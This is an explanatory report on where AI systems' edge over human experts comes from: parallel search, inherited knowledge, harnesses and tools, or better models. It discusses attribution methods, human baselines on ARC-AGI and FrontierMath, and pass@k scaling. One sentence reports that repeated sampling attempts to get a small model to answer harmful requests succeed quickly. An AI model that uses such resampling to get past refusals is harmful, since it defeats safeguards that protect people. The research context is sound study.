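# Where AI's Advantage over Human Thinkers Comes From: Parallel Search, Shared Knowledge and Tools

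## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A general AI model is a trained network, usually a large language model, that handles many kinds of task and was not built for any one of them. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since late 2025, these models have solved some problems that individual experts, and occasionally whole research communities, had left open. The clearest cases are in mathematics. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and AI tools helped to get about 100 of them marked as solved within a few months, according to a count quoted in Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today*. Most of that help was very thorough literature search, but in at least two cases a language model found an original proof with little human input. A much bigger result followed in September 2026, when OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*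 (2026) presented a proof that about 10,000 agents had produced in 88 hours. Mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026).

The simplest explanation of AI's advantage is that a model reasons about as well as a capable human but has more to work with than any person, because it can run many attempts at once, draw on humanity's written knowledge, and work inside software that supplies tools, memory and checking. Noahpinion defends a similar idea, that language models have roughly human-level reasoning and that combining it with the speed, memory and tirelessness computers already had is enough to produce superhuman results. Pueyo goes further and treats intelligence itself as mostly finding and recombining what other people have already thought.

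The rival explanation is that the models have become better thinkers. *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes the mathematician Antonio Auffinger, who recalls that a year earlier the models made things up all the time, whereas now they sustain long chains of argument without wandering off. More copies and more stored knowledge don't obviously explain that change. OpenAI also wrote of a "step change" in the performance of the model behind its proof. The press was divided between the same two explanations. In The Week's round-up of reactions, *Proof*, a writer for Wired calls the method "brute force", while one for The Wall Street Journal sees a technology that is getting much smarter.

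Few people hold either view in its pure form (Noahpinion, for example, predicts superhuman reasoning in mathematics fairly soon), but the two have different implications. If AI's advantage comes mainly from its resources, an older model with a large enough budget should perform nearly as well as a new one, and so should a well-organised group of people with the same library and software. Neither should come close if the advantage comes mainly from the model itself.

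### Models, agents, harnesses and verifiers

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. During training, a developer's computers adjust billions of numbers inside the network until it predicts text well and, in later stages, until its answers score well on tasks. Running the finished network, with those numbers fixed, is called inference. The network takes the tokens so far, computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats the process. When a model "thinks" before it answers, it writes extra tokens of intermediate working, so longer thinking uses more computation, which can be measured by counting tokens.

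The picking normally involves chance, and the same model can therefore answer the same question differently on two runs. This is what makes it useful to try more than once. Inference-time search is computation that a system spends while solving a problem, after training, on producing and comparing candidate solutions. When many attempts run at the same time, independently or with communication between them, it is parallel search. Two quantities describe how well this goes. The success rate per attempt, *p*, is the probability that one attempt by a given system solves a given problem, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts is correct. (Pueyo's "search" means looking through what others know. That belongs under knowledge, and the two senses are easy to run together.)

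An agent is a running copy of a model that takes actions in steps, such as running code or sending messages. A model alone only produces text, so to act it needs a harness, which is the software around it that provides tools, memory, instructions and a loop in which to work. Many papers call this a scaffold. Claude Code and Codex are well-known harnesses. *MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) divides a harness into three procedures. The first assembles the context, meaning the instructions, tool descriptions and history that the model receives at a given step. The second carries out the action the model chooses, collects the result and updates the record. The third decides whether to stop. The paper uses "agent" for the model and harness together, which differs slightly from the definition here but rarely causes confusion, because an agent never runs without a harness.

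A published score for an agent therefore reflects both the model and its harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of the software-engineering tasks in SWE-bench Pro in one standardised harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Someone who saw only the two percentages might well think they came from different generations of model.

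A verifier is anything that checks whether a candidate solution is right, such as a test suite, a human expert, or a proof checker. A proof checker, such as Lean, is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the ones before. Verifiers differ a lot in strictness, and a faulty program can pass tests that cover too few cases. They matter to the dispute because many attempts are of little use if you can't tell which ones succeeded.

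The report compares AI with two human baselines. The individual baseline is the score of one typical or expert person on a task. The collective baseline is the score of a group, which counts a problem as solved if any member solves it or the group solves it together. Mathematicians don't start from nothing either, so the comparison also has to account for cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that grow over generations beyond what any one person could work out alone.

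### Faster, more numerous or better

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied a vocabulary for this dispute by distinguishing three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, somewhat as humans can do things that other animals cannot. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, adds that Bostrom ties each form to the tasks it suits. The collective form, for instance, does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel.

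In these terms, the claim about resources is that the advantage of present AI systems is of the speed and collective kinds. The rival claim is that a good part of it is already of the quality kind. Both claims can use this distinction without assuming that today's systems are superintelligences. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), requires an intellect to greatly exceed human performance "in virtually all domains of interest", which is much harder than beating experts at some mathematics.

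These advantages fit the three forms somewhat loosely. Parallel search is plainly collective, and quick reading is plainly a matter of speed, but knowledge is harder to place. It could count as indirectly collective, since the library is the work of millions of people. This reading fits with how some scholars describe the models, as cultural technologies, and *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, from Programmable Mutter, calls them a means of channelling collective intelligence. Tools have no obvious place among the three forms either. Bostrom deals with them elsewhere in the chapter, where he lists the advantages of digital minds: better memory, exact duplication, and dedicated software for jobs that people do with slow general reasoning.

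Speed and number are not interchangeable. *Superintelligence 5* points out that a collective needs a task it can split and that communication between its parts adds overhead, so a single mind with the same total speed should do at least as well. For example, a person who works ten times as fast finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people at normal speed find it only somewhat sooner than one. The summary's one counterexample is that groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, though it adds that one fast mind could also vary its approach. This is relevant to AI systems because ten thousand copies of one model share the same training, and it isn't obvious how much variety they bring. Holme (2026), in *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, thinks that humanity's ability to solve problems beyond any individual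 is a hollow reason to expect the same of AI agents that socialise.

The word "quality" is also unclear. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence has no natural ranking from less to more. They define general intelligence as the ability to reach many kinds of goal in many kinds of environment, so any single number for it depends on how someone chose to weight the goals. They expect AI systems to combine superhuman performance in some areas with mistakes that few people would make. If that is right, the claim that "the models are better thinkers" is incomplete until someone says which tasks they are better at. For example, a model may have become much better at keeping a forty-page argument consistent without becoming any better at judging which argument is worth making. This weakens only the sweeping version of the rival claim, because one can still ask whether one model does better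 than another on a fixed set of tasks with the same help.

Bostrom also thought that each form could eventually lead to the others, so they differ in what they can do directly but perhaps not in what they can ultimately achieve. Something like this already happens when a developer trains a new model on solutions that an older one found by search, which makes the results of that search part of the new model.

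A second taxonomy comes from the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who were asking which jobs AI will take. The Berkman Klein Center's *Will AI take your job?* (2025) summarises their answer, which is based on speed, scale, scope and sophistication. Scale means doing a task in very many places at once, scope means covering more kinds of task than one person can, and sophistication means handling more factors in a decision than a person can hold in mind. Speed and scale are close to Bostrom's speed and collective forms, and scope overlaps with breadth of knowledge. Sophistication is closest to quality, though a system that weighs a thousand variables need not reason any better about each of them. Schneier and Sanders recommend looking for the bottleneck, the dimension in which people fall short on the task at hand. That advice is sensible here too,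 because when a machine solves an open problem, the explanation depends on whether people had lacked the patience to solve it or the necessary idea.

### What "comes from" can mean

Readers can't tell from a proof alone whether a superior reasoner wrote it or it was the best of ten thousand ordinary attempts. To find out where a success came from, researchers have to change the system and see how the results change. Even then, "comes from" can refer to several quantities, and their values can differ greatly.

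In an invented example, an engineer tests one model on a set of hard problems. The model solves 2% of them on its own, 6% with parallel search, 8% with tools, and 40% with both. Results like these are quite plausible because, without a tool to check them, extra attempts mostly produce more answers with no way to tell which are right. With only one attempt, the checking tool mostly shows that the attempt failed.

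The engineer can measure how much search contributes in two ways. Adding it to the bare model raises success by 4 points, while removing it from the full system lowers success from 40% to 8%, a loss of 32 points. The second method, removing a component and measuring the loss, is called an ablation and is the most common experiment of this kind. Both measurements are correct, but neither method gives results that add up to the full system's 38-point gain over the bare model. Adding each component alone gives gains of 4 and 6 points, which leaves 28 points unexplained. Removing each gives losses of 32 and 34 points, a total of 66, which is more than the full system's entire score of 40.

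The 28 unassigned points are the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when search and tools are both present. The Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a coalition's winnings among its members, gives each component the average of what it adds across every order in which the components could join. Search adds 4 points if it comes first and 32 if it comes last, so it gets 18. Tools add 6 or 34, so they get 20. Together these make up the full gain of 38 points. With two components, each gets its solo gain plus half of the interaction. This equal split is fair in the sense that it favours neither component, but it is a rule for dividing credit, and no experiment could show that the true split was 60 to 40.

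The rule also depends on who counts as a member of the coalition. So far the model has been part of the background. Suppose the engineer repeats the test with an older model:

| | Neither | Search only | Tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newer model | 2% | 6% | 8% | 40% |
| Older model | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Search, tools and the change of model now share the credit for a rise from 1% to 40%. Working through all six orders gives about 12 points to search, 13 to tools and 14 to the newer model. Search's share of the credit has fallen from 47% to 31%, although search itself has not changed. Both sides of the main dispute could use the table to support their case. An advocate of resources could correctly point out that the newer model falls from 40% to 2% without them, and an advocate of better models could correctly reply that the older one reaches only 5% with every resource.

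*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tests all 32 on/off combinations of five harness components: planning instructions, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and self-reflection. On questions that need facts from several documents, tool use contributed by far the most to the performance of a small model with 8 billion parameters, with a Shapley value of 0.177 on a score that runs from 0 to 1. Planning had a negative value, meaning that it lowered the score on average. Adding self-reflection to tool use lowered the small model's score from 0.284 to 0.212 but raised the score of a model with 70 billion parameters from 0.369 to 0.441. The comparison between the two sizes rests on single runs, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but self-reflection seems to have had opposite effects on the two models on the same questions.

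The general argument comes from genetics. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked the habit of attributing a percentage of a human trait to genes. He began by separating two problems that people confuse. One is finding out which of two alternative causes was at work, as when a doctor asks whether a disorder stems from a single rare gene or from many common ones. The other is separating the contributions of several causes that act together to produce one result. Lewontin's example was two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, counting each man's bricks measures his contribution. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick is a senseless way to divide the credit. The same goes for asking how much of a plant's height is due to water and how much to fertilizer.

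"Is it the search or the model?" is worded like the doctor's question, but it has the same structure as the bricklayers' question, because every attempt in a parallel search is made by some model.

Scientists had a standard way round the difficulty, and most of Lewontin's paper is about why it fails. Instead of dividing the height of one plant, they divided the variation in height across many. Wang and colleagues apply the same technique to AI agents. They ran five open-weight models in five harnesses on 107 medical tasks, three times over, and wrote each average score as

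$$y = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_h + \gamma_{mh} + \varepsilon$$

where μ is the overall mean, α the effect of the model, β the effect of the harness, γ the interaction between them and ε the variation between repeated runs. Apart from the letters, this is the equation that Lewontin criticised, with models in place of genotypes and harnesses in place of environments. The harness and the interaction together accounted for about a quarter of the variation.

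Lewontin's objection is that a share like this describes only the particular mixture of cases sampled, so this careful result doesn't mean that a quarter of performance comes from the harness. Had the five models been near-copies of one another, the harness share would have been much larger, even though each harness worked exactly as before. On a leaderboard that runs every model in one standard harness, the harness accounts for none of the variation in scores, but that is no evidence that harnesses don't matter. Similarly, in the invented example, search appears to add 29 points on average if nine tenths of the engineer's runs have tools switched on, but only 7 if one tenth do. Northcott later extended the critique, arguing that analysis of variance is the wrong way to measure the strength of a cause.

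Lewontin allowed an exception for effects that simply add, as when search brings the same number of points with or without tools and for every model. Each component then has a single percentage share, regardless of the order in which components are added or the mixture of cases. Whether effects add has to be checked case by case. In Liu's data for the small model they came fairly close to adding, since a formula with one fixed contribution per component accounted for 92% of the variation among the 32 combinations. But those contributions were fixed only for that model and that test. On school-level arithmetic problems, self-reflection went from contributing almost nothing to being the second most valuable component, after tool use.

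Lewontin wanted to replace shares with the norm of reaction, a table of what happens for each combination of genotype and environment. The engineer's eight cells are such a table. We can't use it to assign a share such as "47% search", but we can use it to find what would happen if one factor changed and the others stayed the same. The answer is definite even if the causes interact, as long as we specify the state of the other factors.

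*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects real comparisons of this type for software repair. With the harness fixed, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the later Opus 4 raised success from 49.0% to 73.2%. With the model fixed at Claude 3.5 Sonnet, success ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.5, the spread across harnesses was only about four points, so here too the size of one effect depended on the other factor. These models are now old, but varying one factor while holding the other fixed is still the design to look for.

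Holding the rest fixed is hard because a harness that suits one model may hinder another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) found that changing the harness can reverse the ranking of models within a single benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured agreement between the rankings from different harnesses and found values from 0.15, on a set of web-browsing tasks, to 0.85, on a set about reproducing scientific results. It recommends that anyone judging the model run the same models in several harnesses and not credit the model with an advantage that appears in only one.

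To measure whether one model is a "better thinker" than another, we need a definition of the term. We can measure search in attempts or tokens, and we can list tools, but reasoning ability has no such unit and shows up only as a difference in results. Lewontin saw the same weakness in his equation, which expresses the effect of the environment in inches of height, never in degrees of temperature. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, complained that Lewontin's own examples blur effects with measurable factors. The workable definition of model quality is therefore the difference in success between models that persists when search budget, reference material and tools are equal.

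That definition doesn't separate a model's quality from the knowledge it absorbed in training. An engineer can quickly switch off search, take away a tool or cut off internet access, but she can't remove what the model absorbed in training without training another model. So if one model beats another under equal conditions because it has absorbed more of the mathematical literature, the difference counts as model quality, even though an advocate of the resource explanation would attribute it to inherited human knowledge.

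## Comparing one person, many people and an AI system

A person's test score also depends on what she learned beforehand, what she may look up and who is helping her. The claim that AI beats humans is therefore incomplete until it names the humans and the help they had. The human side can be a person with no aids, an educated person with a library and a computer, a team, or a research community that works on a problem for decades. AI systems come in similar sizes:

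| Human side | Closest AI counterpart |
|---|---|
| One person without aids | One attempt by a model without tools |
| One educated person with a library and a computer | One agent with tools |
| A team | Several agents, or several attempts pooled |
| A research community over decades | Very many agents working on many problems |

A model without tools is a poor match for a person without aids, because it still has what it absorbed in training. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* makes this point about IQ tests and the bar exam, whose designers assumed that no candidate had memorised thousands of books.

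The individual baseline also depends on who takes the test. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that OpenAI tested an early model on school arithmetic problems about five years ago. The model scored 55%, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. But OpenAI's researchers thought a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

### What the human scores on ARC mean

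ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize Foundation, designed to require reasoning but very little prior knowledge. A task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule turns one grid in each pair into the other, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid. The results table that ARC Prize (2025) published at launch listed human scores of 60% for the average test-taker and 100% for "at least 2 humans".

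Both figures come from the same testing programme. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people worked alone on candidate tasks in a conference room. About nine or ten people tried each task, according to ARC Prize, and the designers kept only the tasks that at least two people solved within two attempts.

A panel like this does far better than its members. If nine people each have a 60% chance of solving a task, independently of one another, the chance that at least two succeed is 1, minus the chance that everyone fails, minus the chance that exactly one person succeeds:

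$$P(\text{at least two}) = 1 - 0.4^9 - 9 \times 0.6 \times 0.4^8 \approx 0.996$$

So a panel of nine people who each fail two tasks in five will almost never miss a task. This assumes that all tasks are equally hard, which they aren't. If only one person in five can solve a given task, the chance that at least two of the nine solve it falls to about 56%. But the designers dropped the tasks that fewer than two people solved, so the panel would have scored 100% whatever the average person scored.

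The figure is still good evidence that the puzzles make sense and that ordinary people can do them, which is what the designers wanted to establish, but it isn't any one person's score. Even the average depends on the method of counting. Chollet and colleagues report 75% when they average by task and 66% when they count every test grid.

By 2026, an AI system had scored between the average test-taker and the human panel on ARC-AGI-2. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its flagship model, reports a score of 95.0%, which is 35 points above the average test-taker and five below the panel. On the easier first version of the test, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model also scored between the two in late 2024. Its 75.7% was above the human average of 64.2% but well below the panel's 98%.

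Other studies of these puzzles show the same gap between one person and several. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions two early testers of the first version who scored 97% and 98% separately and 100% between them. They were probably unusually good at it. *H-ARC* (2024) recruited people online at random, gave each task to ten of them with three attempts apiece, and found that 98.8% of the tasks were solved by at least one person. The paper concludes that humans can in principle solve any of them. That may well be right, but it concerns what some person can do, and predicting a particular person's score requires the average.

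A group also combines what its members know. On *ARCANA* (2026), a set of 200 analogy puzzles, people averaged about 69%, but 96% of the puzzles were each solved by at least two participants. One puzzle depended on Kepler's second law of planetary motion. One of the six people who tried it knew the law, and that person solved it.

### "Humans solve 100%" on ARC-AGI-3

The third version replaces the grids with small video games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) states that humans can solve 100% of these games, meaning that for each game, at least two of about ten members of the public finished every level on their first try.

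ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the 25 public environments that add up to 145 complete solutions in 342 plays, or just 42%. All ten players finished the easiest environment, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. The private environments, which count for official scores, are harder still.

The benchmark's score doesn't measure the share of environments solved, either. It measures how few moves a player needs compared with a human baseline. If *h* is the baseline number of moves for a level and *a* is the number the AI took, then, leaving aside a cap slightly above par, the AI's score for that level is

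$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

so an AI that takes 100 moves where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. To set the baseline, the designers rank everyone who completed the level by number of moves and take the middle person. (They first used the second-best player, but found that one lucky early choice could then set the standard.) People who got stuck on a level don't enter its ranking at all. The baseline therefore describes a typical successful player, which is a higher bar than a typical player.

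An AI with a score of 100% would match that successful player, on average, on every level of every environment. Probably no single tester could do the same. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in OpenAI's own harness, but 62.7% in ARC Prize's standard one. ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, called the higher result effective "human parity". He has a good case in his sense of the term, but the result doesn't show that Astra plays better than the best people.

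### Problems that nobody had solved

Lists of open problems are biased in the opposite direction. *AI in math*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, includes a new benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The benchmark's design guarantees the research community a score of 0%, just as ARC's design guarantees the human panel a score of 100%.

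In October 2026 OpenAI released an internal model's work on such problems. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the model tried about 4,000 problems and produced 372 families of results, using an average of three hours' worth of computation per solution found. If the proofs hold up, one AI system has solved several hundred problems that the whole research community had not, some of which had been open for decades. The count calls for some caution, because three of the 722 manuscripts have already been removed. *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, in the Hindustan Times, also criticizes AI laboratories for publishing papers that people can hardly read.

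However many survive, the sample leaves out every problem that mathematicians had already solved. To find out whether AI is better than the community at mathematics in general, we would need problems chosen without regard to who had solved them. Such problems are hard to find, since a model may have been trained on the solutions to old ones and nobody knows which new ones are solvable. The open problems do establish that AI can now add to what the community had achieved, which is a narrower result but still remarkable.

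### Teams, pooled teams and repeated runs

In 2025 Epoch AI gave people and a model the same mathematics problems. Its FrontierMath benchmark then had 300 questions, ranging from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge Fields medallists. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a contest at MIT in which around forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts formed eight teams. Each team had four and a half hours to work on 23 questions and could use the internet, but not generative AI.

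The average team solved 19% of the questions, or between four and five. OpenAI's o4-mini-medium, then the leading system on FrontierMath, solved 22%, or five, so the claim that "AI beats a team of mathematicians" was based on a difference of less than one question. The better teams solved six. If a question counts as solved when any of the eight teams solved it, the human score rises to 35%, or eight questions.

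Epoch AI thought the pooled score was too generous to the humans, because they had eight attempts and the model had one. It thought the team average was too harsh, because no team had an expert in all four of the advanced fields that the contest covered. Its best guess for human performance on these questions was between the two, at 20–30%. Adjusting for the easier mix of questions in the full benchmark raised the team average to about 30% and the pooled score to about 52%. But the same adjustment would have given the model 37% on the full benchmark, where it had scored 19%, so Epoch AI had little confidence in the adjustment.

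Eight pooled teams should be compared with a model that also gets eight runs. A few months later, Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on FrontierMath 32 times. A single run solved 29% of the problems, and 43% were solved in at least one of eight runs. Pooling therefore added 14 percentage points for the model, compared with 16 for the human teams. The questions were different, so the similar gains may be a coincidence. Pooling also helps teams and models for partly different reasons, because people on different teams have had different educations, while all eight runs use the same model.

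The 35% from the 2025 contest is out of date as a level that AI has yet to reach. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 97.6% on the revised version of FrontierMath's Tier 4, which is harder than anything in that contest. The contest therefore has no team score to compare with this result.

### Forecasters and crowds

In forecasting, people and machines can give probabilities for the same future events and be scored on the outcomes. ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In October 2025 the institute reported scores of 0.081 for superforecasters, who have exceptional records of accuracy, and 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. The general public scored worse than the leading models.

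Each human entry on ForecastBench is the median of many people's forecasts. A median usually beats most of the people who contribute to it, because their errors partly cancel out. A model that trails the superforecaster median could therefore still beat most individual superforecasters. The institute extrapolated that models would catch up with the median around November 2026, so the 2025 figures can't be used to tell who is ahead now.

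The Metaculus Cup, a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus, compares AI with individuals more directly because people enter on their own. In summer 2025, a system from the British start-up Mantic finished eighth. That was a strong result against individual forecasters, but it doesn't show that the system would have beaten a crowd. The system also divided its questions among several models, which arguably made it a small team.

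### What a fair comparison has to equalise

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone gave a general account of how such comparisons go wrong. He distinguished competence, which is what a system knows or can do, from performance, which is what it does on a particular occasion. Tests measure only performance. The distinction comes from linguistics, where it explains how people who know their language's grammar can still make slips when tired or distracted.

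Firestone worried that a difference in performance may come from the conditions of the test. Researchers had built images that look like static or abstract patterns to people, but that image-recognition networks confidently label as everyday objects. The networks had to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people could say "static", so the different answers did not prove that the networks see nothing as we do. When Firestone and a colleague gave people the network's labels to choose from, people picked the network's answer well above chance. He recommended putting human limits on machines, putting machine limits on people, or giving each a version of the task that suits it.

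Pooled scores are mainly evidence of competence, while averages measure performance. If one success among ten people shows that the human mind can solve a puzzle, then one success among ten runs shows that the model can. Lucky guesses weaken both inferences, so it is sensible to require a second success.

In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the cognitive scientist Thomas Griffiths explained why conditions will never match exactly. He argued that human intelligence has adapted to three limits. People have limited time, so they must learn from the experience of a single life, whereas a machine can train on many lifetimes' worth. They also have limited computation. A brain can't add hardware for a hard problem, so people have become good at breaking problems up and deciding what deserves thought. Finally, they have limited communication. People can't copy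 what they know into another head and must rely on language, teaching and institutions, which are slow, whereas a developer can copy a trained model in full.

The collective baseline is hard to interpret because a research community partly makes up for the limits of its members. Comparing a model only with a lone person ignores this, while comparing it only with the community gives people credit for something that no individual has.

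In practice, whatever counts towards a person's ability must also count towards the machine's. A model's training is part of its ability if a mathematician's education is part of hers. If she may use a library and a computer, the agent may use its search tool and run code. If a panel gets credit when any member succeeds, the AI gets credit when any run succeeds. The rule works in both directions, so an AI system with a thousand attempts shouldn't be compared with one person who had a single try. The rule doesn't settle which level to compare, which depends on whether we want to replace an employee, choose a research method or understand minds.

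### Attempts, time and cost

The number of attempts is the easiest thing to equalise. On ARC-AGI-2, a person and an AI system each get two attempts per task, so comparing the system with the average test-taker is fair in this respect. Comparing it with the panel is unfair because nine or ten people with two attempts each have up to 20 between them. A pooled score also assumes a perfect verifier that picks out any correct answer, and outside a benchmark neither the people nor the AI system may have one.

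Time is harder to compare fairly. On ARC-AGI-3, people had to stop after 30 minutes, but only moves count towards the score, so thinking between moves doesn't lower it for people or AI systems. In the FrontierMath contest, the model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem, while participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The time limits in both tests probably lowered the human scores somewhat.

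*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) compares how success rates fall for people and AI models as tasks get longer, measuring a task's length by the time it takes a person. The tasks that recent models complete 80% of the time are about one fifth as long as those they complete half the time. For people, the ratio is about one twenty-fifth, so their success declines much more gradually as tasks get longer.

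Suppose a person and a model each succeed on half of all eight-hour tasks. The model would reach 80% success on tasks of about 1.6 hours, and the person only on tasks of about 20 minutes. The model would be more reliable on tasks shorter than eight hours, and if the curves keep their shapes, the person would be more reliable on longer ones.

Comparing costs can reverse the result. ARC Prize listed the same cost, $17 a task, for the average person and the panel, although the panel's score required nine or ten people per task. If one person's try cost $17, the panel cost about $160 a task. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the o3 preview cost $20,000 a task in its most expensive setting, in which it scored 88% on the first version of ARC. It beat the average person, but the same money would have paid for more than a thousand human tries, and a panel of ten had already reached 98%. The preview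 dates from late 2024, and its price is a poor guide to what current models cost.

Cost still matters for newer systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the company's agents complete without help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. At list prices, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026. A fair comparison would give a researcher without agents the same money to spend on something else, such as assistants. OpenAI asked its researchers about roughly this trade, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best coding agents for three months. This is a stated preference from people who build the product, but it at least measures the value of agents and staff in the same unit.

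No comparison can equalise budget, number of attempts and time all at once. Equal budgets usually buy different numbers of attempts, and the same number of attempts takes people and AI systems different amounts of time. Anyone who claims that AI beats humans should therefore state which quantity was equal and report the other two.

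## Parallel search, with and without communication

Of budget, time and number of attempts, the last has the simplest theory. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of solving a problem on every attempt, and the attempts are independent. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds, which gives

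$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Suppose two models each make 10,000 attempts at the same problem. If the first succeeds once in a thousand attempts, it will almost certainly find a solution, because the chance that every attempt fails is about 1 in 22,000. If the second succeeds once in a million, it has only about a 1% chance. The first model needs about 700 attempts to have a 50% chance of finding a solution, and the second needs about 700,000. When *p* is small, the chance of finding a solution depends almost entirely on the product of *p* and *k*, so proposing right answers a thousand times as often helps about as much as making a thousand times as many attempts.

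This formula partly supports both sides of the dispute. Search can make up for a weaker model, but a model with a tenth of the chance of success per attempt needs about ten times as many attempts, and a developer who already runs 10,000 agents can't easily run ten million. The formula also limits how much search can explain. If 10,000 attempts produced a solution, *p* was not far below one in 10,000 unless the developer was very lucky. A program that typed symbols at random would never get near that rate on a hard theorem, however many computers it had.

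### From one problem to many

The formula holds for a single problem but gives badly wrong results when applied to an average. GPT-5 solved 29% of FrontierMath problems in a single run. If *p* had been 29% for every problem, it would have solved 94% of them at least once in eight runs, but it solved only 43%. The model evidently solved some problems on almost every run and others on almost none.

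This mixture explains a pattern that Brown and colleagues found in 2024, when they drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from several language models. The average success rate kept rising over the whole range, but slowly and very regularly:

$$-\log(\text{average pass@}k) \approx a\,k^{-b}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and benchmark. Once most problems have been solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved, so that share falls as a power of *k*. On a single problem, by contrast, the chance of total failure shrinks by the same factor with every extra attempt, which is much faster.

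Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, showed why the share of unsolved problems can fall slowly even though the chance of failing each problem falls exponentially with more attempts. After *k* attempts, the unsolved problems are mostly those where *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is below about 1/*k*. If the share of problems with *p* below some small value *x* is proportional to *x* to the power *b*, the unsolved share falls roughly as *k* to the power −*b*. With *b* = 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the unsolved share, and halving it again takes another factor of ten. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law appears only if the very hard problems are distributed in this way. They also found that attempts to get the small model Llama 3 8B to answer harmful requests succeeded faster than any power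 law, because no request had a very low chance of success per attempt.

Nobody can directly measure the lowest success rates, though. A problem that a model fails 10,000 times may have a *p* of one in 20,000 or of zero, and more search can help only in the first case. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that its own forecasts could not resolve success rates below one in 10,000.

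The best evidence on where extra effort stops helping recent models comes from the UK's AI Security Institute. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave models released up to spring 2026 far larger token budgets than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly within a run. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised scores by about 12 percentage points on average, but the sample had only 12 problems, so the gain amounts to between one and two problems. Scores rose by a similar amount on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields. On the software tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, nearly doubling an already large budget added just 0.3 points. On hacking exercises, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

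Models got 90% of the benefit of resubmitting answers within three submissions on FrontierMath and within about 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. After that, they tended to repeat themselves. When McFadyen and colleagues gave the models no feedback on whether their answers were right, 94% of FrontierMath runs ended because the model had given equivalent answers several times in a row, and only 6% because it had run out of tokens. This suggests that the models usually stopped finding new answers well before they reached the token limit. Unlike Brown's independent samples, these retries came from models that could see their earlier answers.

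### Recognising the right answer

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k sampled answers is right, but someone still has to identify the right answer, which gets harder as right answers become rarer.

Suppose 100,000 attempts have a success rate of one in a thousand, and a verifier accepts every right answer but also 1% of the wrong ones. It accepts all 100 right answers and 999 of the 99,900 wrong ones, so only about 9% of accepted answers are right. In general, if *f* is the false-acceptance rate and the verifier misses nothing, the share of accepted answers that are right is

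$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)f}$$

| Success rate per attempt | Right answers among those accepted, *f* = 1% | Right answers among those accepted, *f* = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 1% |

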